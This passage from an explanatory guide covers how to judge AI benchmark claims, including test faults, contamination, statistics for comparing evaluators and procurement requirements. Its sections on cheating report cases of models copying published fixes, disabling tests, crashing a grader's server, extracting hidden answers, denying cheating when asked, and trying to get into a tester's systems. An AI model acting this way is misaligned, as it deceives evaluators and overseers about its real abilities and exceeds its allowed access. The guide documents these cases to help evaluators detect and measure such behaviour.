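A model can pass some faulty tasks more easily because their tests are too lenient. These tests accept wrong solutions, which pushes scores up. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to add a cache, which stores data for reuse. The tests checked only how the code handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. Other tests are so strict that they reject right solutions, which pushes scores down. In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected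 two.

The two effects can be put in a formula. If the tests reject a share a of right solutions and accept a share b of wrong ones, a model that really solves a share t of the tasks will score

t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

Suppose a and b are both 10%. A model that solves 90% of the tasks will score 82%, and one that solves 40% will score 42%, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 40. A model that solves half the tasks will still score 50%, even though a tenth of its marks are wrong.

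Dan and colleagues, a team from Reflection AI and Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, repaired 391 of the benchmark's tasks and discarded 89. They classified the main fault in 403 of these 480 tasks as one that could reject correct work, and in 56 as one that made the task too easy. The total of 480 isn't comparable to OpenAI's counts of 200 or 249 broken tasks, because in 223 of these tasks the only specific repair was to the grading files, often so that the grader ran only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole collection.

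On the 642 tasks that remain, the best system scores 99.4%. Newer models account for some of the rise from 80.3%, but the repairs contributed too. In a sample of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system tested had failed 18 before the repair. All the leading systems now solve 15.

A test may be too strict if several strong models fail it with similar, reasonable answers. For its earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That percentage can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked the tasks most likely to be flawed. It found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500.

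Checking only failures also misses lenient tests, because models usually pass them, so someone has to check the passes too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, hired maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review models' fixes. It concluded that many fixes that pass the tests would not be accepted into the real software. However, maintainers can reject working code for its style, so not every rejection means that a test was too lenient.

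Checking that the reference solution passes and an empty submission fails is quick and catches the worst faults. A slower check is to give the instructions to a competent person who has not seen the reference solution and grade her work. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer do this when their engineers rewrote instructions after the audits, and kept a rewrite only if the second engineer's solution passed. Automated audits also need human review because they raise false alarms. The engineers rejected the complaints against 45 of the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged.

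### Answers in the training data

When a model passes a task that should be impossible, it may have seen the answer in training. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting with a particular name, which the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the name from the software's release notes.

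A tester can also check for contamination by asking a model to recite the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions.

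This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. A model might recite a fix it could have worked out anyway, or benefit from training on a task it can't recite.

Testers can measure the gain better with held-out tasks, which they keep from developers so that models cannot train on them. If a model does much better on public tasks than on held-out tasks of equal difficulty, contamination is a likely reason.

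The ARC Prize Foundation has made this comparison a rule for open-source systems that outsiders submit. It verifies a new score only if the system's results on the public and semi-private tasks differ by no more than 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because the foundation considers the two sets of tasks well matched in difficulty only in ARC-AGI-2.

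A limit of 15 points is loose, because a system that scored 14% on the public games and 0% on the semi-private ones would meet it. But a much tighter limit would reject legitimate systems by chance, because with 25 public and 55 semi-private games, the gap between two scores near 50% can have a standard error of up to 12 points.

Close agreement can also mean that both sets have leaked. The foundation therefore tracks the gap over time, because a narrowing gap can be a sign that models have been exposed to the semi-private tasks. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

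When the sets differ in difficulty, an older model can help separate that difference from contamination. Suppose Larch-2 scores 72% on the public bookkeeping tasks and 60% on a held-out set, while a model trained before the public tasks appeared scores 55% and 50%. The older model's five-point gap can't come from contamination, so it is a rough estimate of the difference in difficulty. Larch-2's gap is 12 points, which leaves seven unexplained. With 100 tasks in each set, seven points could easily be chance, so this check needs large sets.

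### Cheating during the test

A model with internet access or control of a computer can also get answers during a test. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, call it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, even if the model broke no stated rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intention is what matters for the score, because passing in an unintended way is not evidence of the skill.

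CAISI searched its past test records and found these cases:

| Benchmark | What models did | Runs solved by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

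On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request written to exploit a flaw and make the server hang. It sent an endless stream of random data instead, and the grader counted the unresponsive server as a success. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models it examined on Cybench had tried at least once to guess the secret answer. None succeeded, so these attempts did not raise their scores.

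CAISI published these figures in 2025, and some newer models cheat far more. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at max effort. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had found the published fix, usually on the web, instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed off the projects' history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes it hard to dismiss the audit as an attack on a rival. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

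How often a model cheats is a poor guide to how much its score is inflated. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points (63% of 87.1), but its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. If the restrictions did not lower the score in any other way, the model could have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Dan and colleagues had a similar result with a leading model that passed 351 tasks after copying fixes from the website GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, about two-thirds.

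Cheating can also reorder a ranking, because some models cheat more often than others. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents after finding that some models had copied solutions from projects' histories. After it substituted a different benchmark, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness rose from 65 points to 76 and passed Opus 4.8, which had 73.

Telling models not to cheat helps only a little. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in data-analysis tasks and judged that seven agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by 6.2 points. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute found attempted cheating in every model it examined for this behaviour. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently admit to cheating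 when asked and often left it out of their written reasoning. Testers therefore have to check what the model did as well as what it wrote.

Faulty tasks can also lead to cheating. AISI once set up a hacking task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

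In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

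| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The choice of rule determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol looks like an ordinary leading model or one far ahead of the rest.

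Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the tester excludes those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it would be shorter than these tasks under the first rule, about equal to them under the second and longer under the third. Tests have few very long tasks, so a few disputed runs can change the estimate a lot.

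Each rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who needs the work done within the rules, but it underrates a model that could have solved the task without cheating, as the results of blocking GitHub suggest many could. Leaving out the runs with cheating makes the remaining tasks too easy if models cheat more on tasks they find hard, which they may well do. It also cost METR all its data on several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means, which is rarely what a claim about skill refers to.

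METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models. A new run with the loopholes closed would be better evidence than any of the three estimates from the old run.

### Reading transcripts and rescoring

A transcript is the record of everything a model wrote and did during a run, including the commands it gave and the replies it received. A long test can produce more transcripts than anyone could read. The number a tester should read depends on what rate of cheating would matter if it went undetected. If a share r of runs involve cheating, the chance that a random sample of n runs contains none is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a sample size of about 3/r. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one case, a tester needs about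 60 transcripts when the rate is 5% and about 300 when it is 1%. At the 0.2% rate that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified, she would need about 1,500, so reading a few at random is unlikely to find rare cheating.

She can read fewer by concentrating on passes, since only successful cheating raises the score. Suppose she has 587 passes on 731 tasks and considers an error of up to 3 points too small to matter. Three points is 22 tasks, or 3.7% of the passes, so a random sample of about 80 passes is enough.

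The following procedure uses that sample and draws on the methods of CAISI, METR and AISI.

1. **Search every run automatically.** She looks for internet requests, changes to test files, searches of a project's history and passes with suspiciously few steps. She then has AI models review each transcript. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving three models the intended solution, the original mark and examples of cheating, then averaging their confidence.
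2. **Choose what people will read.** This includes every flagged pass, 80 random passes with no flag, and 30 random failures. Thirty failures give her a 96% chance of seeing at least one wrong rejection if a tenth of the failures are wrong. She adds any task that all the strong models failed. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, also suggest runs that hit a limit and models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones.
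3. **Label the runs.** Two people independently mark each run as genuine, cheating, wrongly marked or spoiled by a technical fault. They should not know what the AI reviewers decided. If they find cheating in the passes with no flag, the automatic search has missed something, so she improves it, runs it again and draws a new sample.
4. **Rescore.** She corrects wrong marks, then calculates the score with cheating counted as failure, left out and counted as success. If the three scores differ by more than her margin, she reports them all.
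5. **Close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.** CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing leaked answers, blocking internet access that the task does not need and stating the rules clearly. The finished work should also go to a fresh computer for grading. Dan and colleagues showed why with a script that did no work and replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". The original grader, which ran on the same machine, gave it full marks.

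For example, Larch-2 scored 72% on 100 bookkeeping tasks, few enough that the tester can read every transcript to rescore it. Among the 72 passes, she finds six in which the model copied the total from an answer file left on the computer, and three in which the grader accepted an answer that was missing its minus sign. Among the 28 failures, she finds five correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

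| Treatment | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Marks corrected, cheating counted as success | 74 of 100 | 74% |
| Marks corrected, cheating left out | 68 of 94 | 72% |
| Marks corrected, cheating counted as failure | 68 of 100 | 68% |
| Six tasks rerun without the answer file, three solved | 71 of 100 | 71% |

The final score is only one point below the published one, but 11 of the 100 marks have changed. Anyone comparing Larch-2 task by task with a rival should use the corrected marks and check the rival's transcripts in the same way.

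## Weighing sources that disagree

Sometimes two results still differ by more than chance would explain after a tester has checked the settings, the model and the test itself. For example, Anthropic reported 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI reported 55%. In such cases, the reader has to decide how much weight to give each source.

Committees that compare national measurement laboratories regularly face results that disagree. CCQM, the international committee for chemistry and biology, advises its working groups to choose candidate laboratories by their track record before evaluating the results (*Estimation of a consensus KCRV and associated Degrees of Equivalence*, 2013). The order matters because a reader who has already seen the scores can usually find a reason to distrust the one she dislikes.

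### What to check about a source

An evaluator's competence is specific to a kind of test. Someone who is excellent at marking mathematics may be poor at building a harness for a coding agent, so the reader should look for the evaluator's earlier work on similar benchmarks and for known scores the evaluator has reproduced.

A developer can read its model's private reasoning and try every setting, which helps it find out the most the model can do. An outside evaluator often has only the access a customer has, so its result is usually a better guide to what a customer will get.

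Developer funding is less of a problem if the developer can't influence the result. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath and provided computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. It then published Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4.

The owner of a test may know the answers and can decide who else uses it. A reader should also ask whether the evaluator is free to publish. If an evaluator needs a developer's permission, a reader can learn very little from the absence of a bad result.

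A record of correcting errors counts in an evaluator's favour, even when the list is long. Large benchmarks nearly always contain mistakes, so an empty list often means that nobody has looked. Epoch AI keeps a dated log of corrections to FrontierMath. In January 2026 it found a grading error in one Tier 4 problem and a wording error in another. It regraded the old answers to the first and reran the second on every model that had scored above 10%. All the models that gained were OpenAI's, and OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Because the log lists the models and the reasons for the changes, a suspicious reader can check what happened. She could fairly object that Epoch did not rerun the reworded problem on models below 10%, although one problem is worth only about two points.

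### Two benchmarks that AI companies helped pay for

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*, five AI companies sponsored ARC-AGI-3, and all agreed to the foundation's standard testing policy. Under the current policy, sponsors have no say over results and no privileged access to the hidden tasks. The foundation publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already public. If it leaves out an effort level, it explains why. Three outside academics review its methods, but not each result.

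The policy sets no deadline for publishing a result if the developer never releases the model, so a developer could have several candidate models tested and release only the best. The foundation discourages this by telling companies that its tests are not a development tool, but it sets no limit on the number of tests.

OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 FrontierMath problems, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains. OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems for which it was to receive only the statements. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

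Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 with a record score. Even then, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role. Most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI has since apologised for its lack of openness and promised to disclose funding and access from the start.

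OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, according to an Epoch AI statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The 50 held-out problems provide a partial check, because a model that had trained on the solutions to the other 250 should do worse on the held-out ones. The check is weak because, for a model that scores about 25%, the gap between its scores on the two sets would have to exceed about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

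The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still own and see the statements of FrontierMath's held-out problems. A developer with the statements could hire mathematicians to solve the problems, or train its model on similar ones. OpenAI can keep the statements because it owns them, whereas companies that receive the ARC Prize Foundation's hidden tasks during a test must not keep them.

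None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. The funding also did not stop Epoch AI from publishing an o3 score that, as Crouse reported, was far below OpenAI's. The ownership mainly makes OpenAI's high scores on FrontierMath weaker evidence. Its rivals did not have the same access, so their scores are less open to this doubt. A narrow OpenAI lead is therefore weaker evidence than an equally narrow lead for a rival.

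Epoch AI set different terms for a later set of unsolved problems. According to its *FrontierMath* page, it charges for access to the programs that check answers, but commits to offering access uniformly and giving no one exclusive rights.

### When several evaluators count as one

Four evaluators who agree that a developer's claim is wrong may all be mistaken if they used the same test harness, because a fault in the harness could cause the same error in all four results.

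The effect can be calculated. Suppose n evaluators have errors of the same typical size, and a share ρ of the variance of each error comes from something they all have in common. Their average is then only as precise as the average of this many independent evaluators:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four evaluators whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 count for only 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6, independent evaluators. Even a hundred would count for fewer than two, because averaging reduces only the errors they don't share.

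Hosting companies are a likely source of shared error. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies faults at the host as the biggest cause of mistakes in evaluations. When Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath, it used the host Fireworks to keep the problems secure. Requests failed very often, so it took a random sample of 100 problems and retried each until it finished. Evaluators who had used the same host and marked failed requests as wrong answers could have agreed on a score that was much too low. Epoch AI also compared Fireworks with DeepSeek's own service on public benchmarks, and the model did equally well on both. Matching results make it much less likely that the host is distorting the answers.

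Two websites may also report the same test result. Epoch AI takes some of the scores in its database from benchmarks' official leaderboards, and cites the source of each. A reader who finds the same score in both places should count it once.

When evaluators who share a set-up disagree, their results still help the reader narrow down the cause. If two evaluators use the same tasks, harness and host but get different scores, the difference probably comes from something else.

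### How measurement laboratories compare results

Laboratories that measure pollutants in water or the flow of gas through a pipe regularly test the same sample or instrument and compare their results. The main aim of these interlaboratory comparisons, according to the Finnish Environment Institute (Syke), is to help each laboratory monitor its reliability and correct its mistakes.

The organiser of a proficiency test first needs a reference value. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Chemical Proficiency Testing Statistical Manual* (2024) lists several ways to get one: adding a known amount of a substance to the sample, using a certified material, or paying a reference laboratory. If none of these is practical, the organiser uses the participants' consensus, provided there are at least six results. AI evaluators can't prepare a model with a known score, so they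 usually have to compare one uncertain result with another.

The laboratories then calculate the normalised difference:

E_n = (x − X) / √(U_x² + U_X²)

Here x is the laboratory's result and X is the reference value. U_x and U_X are their expanded uncertainties, which are normally twice their standard errors. A result is acceptable if E_n is between −1 and 1. An E_n of 1 therefore means a gap of about two standard errors, close to the 1.96 threshold at which a gap needs an explanation. If a laboratory does not report an uncertainty, the Australian manual sets it to zero, which makes it harder for the laboratory to pass.

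If we treat Anthropic's 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this way, using Epoch AI's 55% and standard error of 3 points as the reference, the result is 10/√(0² + 6²), or 1.67, so Anthropic would fail.

An E_n above 1 means that the comparison has not confirmed the uncertainty the laboratory claimed. The laboratory may have been too confident, but this does not prove that its value is wrong. The next step is to look for copying errors and other mistakes. CCQM allows its working groups to remove a result at this stage only if they find a specific error or the laboratory withdraws it. They cannot remove a value just because it looks odd, since a correct measurement can look odd among poorer ones.

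If the results still disagree, the organisers can give extreme values less weight or increase the uncertainty of the combined result. When the disagreement is severe, for example when the results fall into several separate groups, CCQM considers it prudent to give up on a reference value and investigate the cause. A website that averages incompatible benchmark scores into a single figure does so without investigating why they disagree.

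E_n also has a flaw, because a laboratory can pass by being imprecise. Frahm and Wright (2022), in *Evaluating Inter-laboratory Comparison Data*, doubled the scatter in one laboratory's repeated measurements, and its E_n improved from 1.03 to 0.79. They recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases where the uncertainty from the comparison is more than twice that of the laboratory's own reference equipment. In one comparison of flow meters, every laboratory passed with one meter, but the ratio of these uncertainties reached 12, so the passes meant very little. A second, steadier meter gave conclusive results.

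### One claim and two evaluators

Suppose Larch claims that Larch-2 gets 80% of bookkeeping tasks right. Two equally reputable evaluators each test it on about 200 new tasks. One measures 70% and the other 78%, each with a standard error of 3 points, and nobody can find a reason for the difference.

Larch gives no margin of error, so its E_n values use only the evaluators' margins. Its result fails the comparison with one evaluator (E_n = 10/6 ≈ 1.67) and easily passes the comparison with the other (E_n = 2/6 ≈ 0.33). The evaluators only just agree with each other (E_n = 8/√(6² + 6²) ≈ 0.94).

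Simple pooling weights each result by one divided by its squared standard error. The weights are equal here, so the average is 74%, with a standard error of 3/√2, or 2.1 points. Larch's claim of 80% is 2.8 standard errors higher. If the model's true score were 80%, a gap this large would happen about 0.5% of the time.

This assumes that both evaluators measured exactly the same thing and that their results differ only by chance. If their harnesses or hosts differ in some unnoticed way, Larch-2 may have a slightly different true score in each laboratory. The calculation then needs a between-laboratory variance, τ².

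A common way to estimate τ² is the DerSimonian-Laird method, which Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues (2020), in *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual*, describe as the most widely used for combining medical studies. It starts by measuring how far the results are from their average:

Q = (70 − 74)²/3² + (78 − 74)²/3² = 3.56

If two laboratories' results differed only by chance, Q would be about 1 on average. When the two results are equally precise, the method calculates τ² by multiplying the amount by which Q exceeds 1 by the squared standard error, so τ² = 2.56 × 9 = 23. Each result now has a variance of 9 + 23 = 32, so their average has a standard error of √(32/2), or 4 points.

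| Method | Average | Standard error | 95% range | Does it include 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | 74% | 2.1 | 69.8% to 78.2% | No |
| Allowing for differences between laboratories | 74% | 4.0 | 66.2% to 81.8% | Yes |
| Also allowing for having only two laboratories | 74% | 4.0 | 23% to 100% | Yes |

With a standard error of 4 points, the claim is only 1.5 standard errors above the best estimate, so the gap no longer needs an explanation, and the data can't settle whether the claim is accurate. Larch can't treat this as confirmation, because the best estimate is still 74% and the gap could still be more than 12 points.

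The interval in the last row is so wide because τ² is estimated from a single difference, between 70% and 78%. With only two results, the usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors becomes 12.7. The estimate of τ² is also very sensitive to small changes. If the lower result had been 74% instead of 70%, a shift of little more than one standard error, the estimate would have been zero and the standard error would have gone back to 2.1.

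Koepke and colleagues consider the DerSimonian-Laird method most appropriate for ten or more laboratories. For fewer, they recommend a Bayesian method that starts from an assumption about how much laboratories usually differ, but warn that even this method may have difficulties when there are only two. They call it "statistical malpractice" to try several methods and keep the one that gives the most welcome result. Larch would prefer a standard error of 4 and a rival would prefer 2.1, so the reader should choose the method before knowing which side it helps.

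Past comparisons can supply some of the missing information. If the same evaluators had typically differed by a τ of 3 points on similar benchmarks, the standard error would be √((9 + 9)/2), or 3, and the claim would be two standard errors too high. CCQM counts agreement in at least three earlier comparisons on similar materials as a reason to treat new results as consistent. It expects more disagreement when the material or method is new, which is common in AI testing.

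The reader can also check each laboratory's internal statistics. NIST's *OWM PT Supplemental Report* (2023) requires a more rigorous check of these when only two or three laboratories are compared. For a similar check, an AI evaluator could provide repeated runs and its scores for models that many others have tested.

A buyer who plans her own test is effectively a third laboratory. If τ is about 4.8 points, the DerSimonian-Laird estimate, another test of the same size could give anything from 60% to 88%. A score between the two evaluators' results, or a little outside them, would not be grounds for accusing either evaluator of incompetence.

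### Reports that nobody publishes

Suppose Larch announces that an independent firm has confirmed its claim. The value of the firm's finding as evidence depends partly on whether anyone would have heard about an unfavorable one.

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a test result should change their confidence in a claim. They multiply their starting odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the firm's test supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 30% of the time, a supportive result has a likelihood ratio of 80/30, or about 2.67. A reader who started at even odds should then think the claim is 73% likely to be true (2.67/3.67).

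Now suppose the contract lets Larch suppress unfavourable reports. If the reader knows that Larch commissioned exactly one test, the favourable report is as strong evidence as before, because she would still have seen it 80% of the time if the claim were true and 30% if it were false. If no report appears, she can infer that the result was unfavourable and lower her estimate to 22%.

The favourable report is weaker evidence if Larch may have commissioned several tests and announced only a good one. If it commissions five, the chance that a false claim gets at least one favourable result is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The table assumes that the tests are independent and that the reader learns only that at least one was favourable.

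| Tests commissioned | Chance of a favourable report if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 73% |
| 2 | 96% | 51% | 1.88 | 65% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 83% | 1.20 | 55% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

After ten secret tests, the announcement is almost worthless, even if the firm that wrote the report was honest and competent.

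A reader rarely knows how many tests there were, but she can average over the possibilities. If she thinks one test and five tests are equally likely, the chance of seeing a favourable report is 90% for a true claim and 57% for a false one. After seeing a favourable report, she should estimate a 61% chance that the claim is true.

The example starts from even odds, but other claims may call for a different starting point. Epoch AI found that most developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond were close to its own, so for a similar claim about a simple question-and-answer test, a reader might reasonably start at 80%. One openly reported test would raise that to 91%, while one result announced out of five secret tests would raise it only to 83%. A reader has less reason to start so high for tests with many steps, where harnesses can change scores by tens of points.

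Before relying on a favourable report, a buyer should ask the developer how many evaluations it commissioned, whether she can see all of them, and whether the evaluators were free to publish. If the developer refuses to answer, she should assume it commissioned several.

### How much evidence is enough

The evidence that a reader needs depends on what a mistake would cost. She should rely on a claim only when

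odds that the claim is true > cost of relying on a false claim / cost of rejecting a true one

Suppose buying Larch-2 would cost an accounting firm $200,000 if the claim were false, and turning it down would cost $50,000 in lost savings if the claim were true. The firm should buy only if the odds that the claim is true are better than 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A single favourable report raises the probability only to 73%, so the firm should not buy yet. A second, independent favourable report would raise it to 88%, which is enough. If the second evaluator had just repeated the first one's test with the same harness and host, the probability would rise much less.

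The firm can use the same costs to work out how much another test is worth. At a probability of 73%, turning Larch-2 down has an expected cost of about $36,000. If the firm instead commissioned another independent test and followed its result, the expected cost of buying on a false claim or rejecting a true one would be about $24,000. The test is therefore worth buying if it costs less than about $12,700. But if a bad purchase cost only $20,000, the firm could buy at any probability above 29%, and even the best result from five secret tests would be enough to justify buying.

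When a false claim could do 100 times as much damage as a needless rejection, the odds that the claim is true have to be better than 100 to 1 to justify accepting it. Starting from even odds, that would take five favourable reports of this quality from evaluators who share no source of error, and few claims about AI systems have so many. A stricter test is usually better. Passing a test that true claims pass 80% of the time and false claims pass 1% of the time multiplies the odds by 80, whereas four of the weaker reports together multiply them by about 51.

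## Writing requirements that a supplier can be tested against

With specification-based procurement, a buyer can purchase a system without first deciding whether the developer's score or the evaluators' score is right. She writes down the results she needs and how she will check them, and makes payment depend on the outcome. The US Army bought its first aeroplane this way.

Published scores can help a buyer draw up a shortlist and guess what a supplier could achieve, but they give her little protection once she has paid. If her contract requires only "state-of-the-art accuracy" and the system disappoints her, the supplier can point to a benchmark where the system did well.

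### What suppliers disclose when asked

Asking the supplier for more information is cheaper than testing, and many US public bodies do it with a form. The GovAI Coalition, a group made up mainly of state and local governments, publishes one such form, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two reviewers independently scored the forms on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, then settled disagreements by discussion.

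Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. Twenty-two got the lowest mark on training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure. The figures suppliers did report were hard to interpret. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and no supplier used a public dataset on which a buyer could repeat the test.

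Some suppliers had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on. Others feared that public-records laws would let competitors obtain their answers. Many also treated the form as an advertisement, understandably, since the coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of completed forms.

The scale measures how much suppliers disclosed, so a false answer could score well. The study also did not check whether buyers with fuller forms chose better systems. But it is good evidence that buyers could not judge quality from most of these forms. Kuehnert and colleagues advise local governments to use the forms to start a conversation, and suggest adding independent audits, pilots or tests.

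A buyer can also turn a vague answer into a requirement. If a supplier reports 90% accuracy on internal tests, she can ask it to guarantee 90% on questions from her own office. If the supplier refuses because her questions are harder than its own, the 90% figure is a poor guide to the accuracy she would get.

### Weak requirements in US agencies

Large buyers struggle with this too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, had trouble defining requirements and working out how to test systems before and after awarding a contract. The sample is not representative, and much of the evidence is what officials told the auditors.

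Maven, a Department of Defense system that searches images for possible targets, began without well-defined requirements because the department wanted it quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. They have been adding performance requirements to later contracts.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a system to help write plans for reducing disaster damage. To save time, it used an existing contract that did not allow it to require tests from the supplier after the award. Another FEMA system looked for damaged buildings in aerial images. Officials found that it was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They kept no record of what they had told the supplier, and FEMA continued with it for another year before retiring the system. If the contract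 had set a separate threshold for each dwelling type and region, these weaknesses would have counted as failures that the supplier had to fix.

Some agencies have tested AI systems before making a large commitment. GAO reports that Maven officials gave several suppliers small contracts to try out their systems. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, is testing several AI models before awarding multi-year contracts for its chatbot platform.

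### Outcomes or design

An outcome requirement states a result, such as the Army's 40 miles per hour, and leaves the method to the supplier. A design requirement states what the system must contain, such as a button that lets a clerk overrule it, or how it must work.

Requirements that specify an outcome are usually better when the buyer can measure the result before she pays, because the supplier probably knows more than she does about how to achieve it. They also last longer, because a buyer who specifies a particular technique may be stuck with it when a cheaper one would work.

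Design requirements are better when a failure would be rare or would be found too late. A test on a few hundred cases will almost certainly miss a disastrous error that happens once in 100,000, so the buyer may want a person to approve every decision. A benefits office that has to justify a decision in court needs a log that the system made at the time of the decision.

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn broad principles into requirements that can be tested. For transparency, the tender makes it mandatory that users get an understandable explanation of each recommendation, and users check these explanations in realistic scenarios before the buyer accepts the system. The tender can also give extra credit to suppliers whose explanations are clearer. For a public case-handling system, the paper suggests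 a clause requiring that staff can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision.

The method is a proposal, and the team leaves testing it in practice to later work. The team also warns that a means of human control can exist on paper but be unusable, for instance because staff have too little time. A buyer can guard against this by adding an outcome requirement. For example, she could plant wrong recommendations in a normal day's cases and require staff to catch a stated share of them.

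### "Highly accurate document summaries"

Suppose Larch offers an accounting firm "highly accurate document summaries" of its clients' leases. No result could prove this claim wrong, so the firm replaces it with a requirement:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Population of cases | Leases in English, up to 80 pages long, that clients sent the firm in the past year. The firm draws typed and scanned leases at random in separate groups |
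| Measure | Harm points: 10 for each wrong or invented amount, date or party, 5 for each missing option to renew or end the lease, and 1 for each smaller mistake |
| Threshold | In each group, an average of no more than 1 point per summary, and no more than 2% of summaries with a 10-point mistake |
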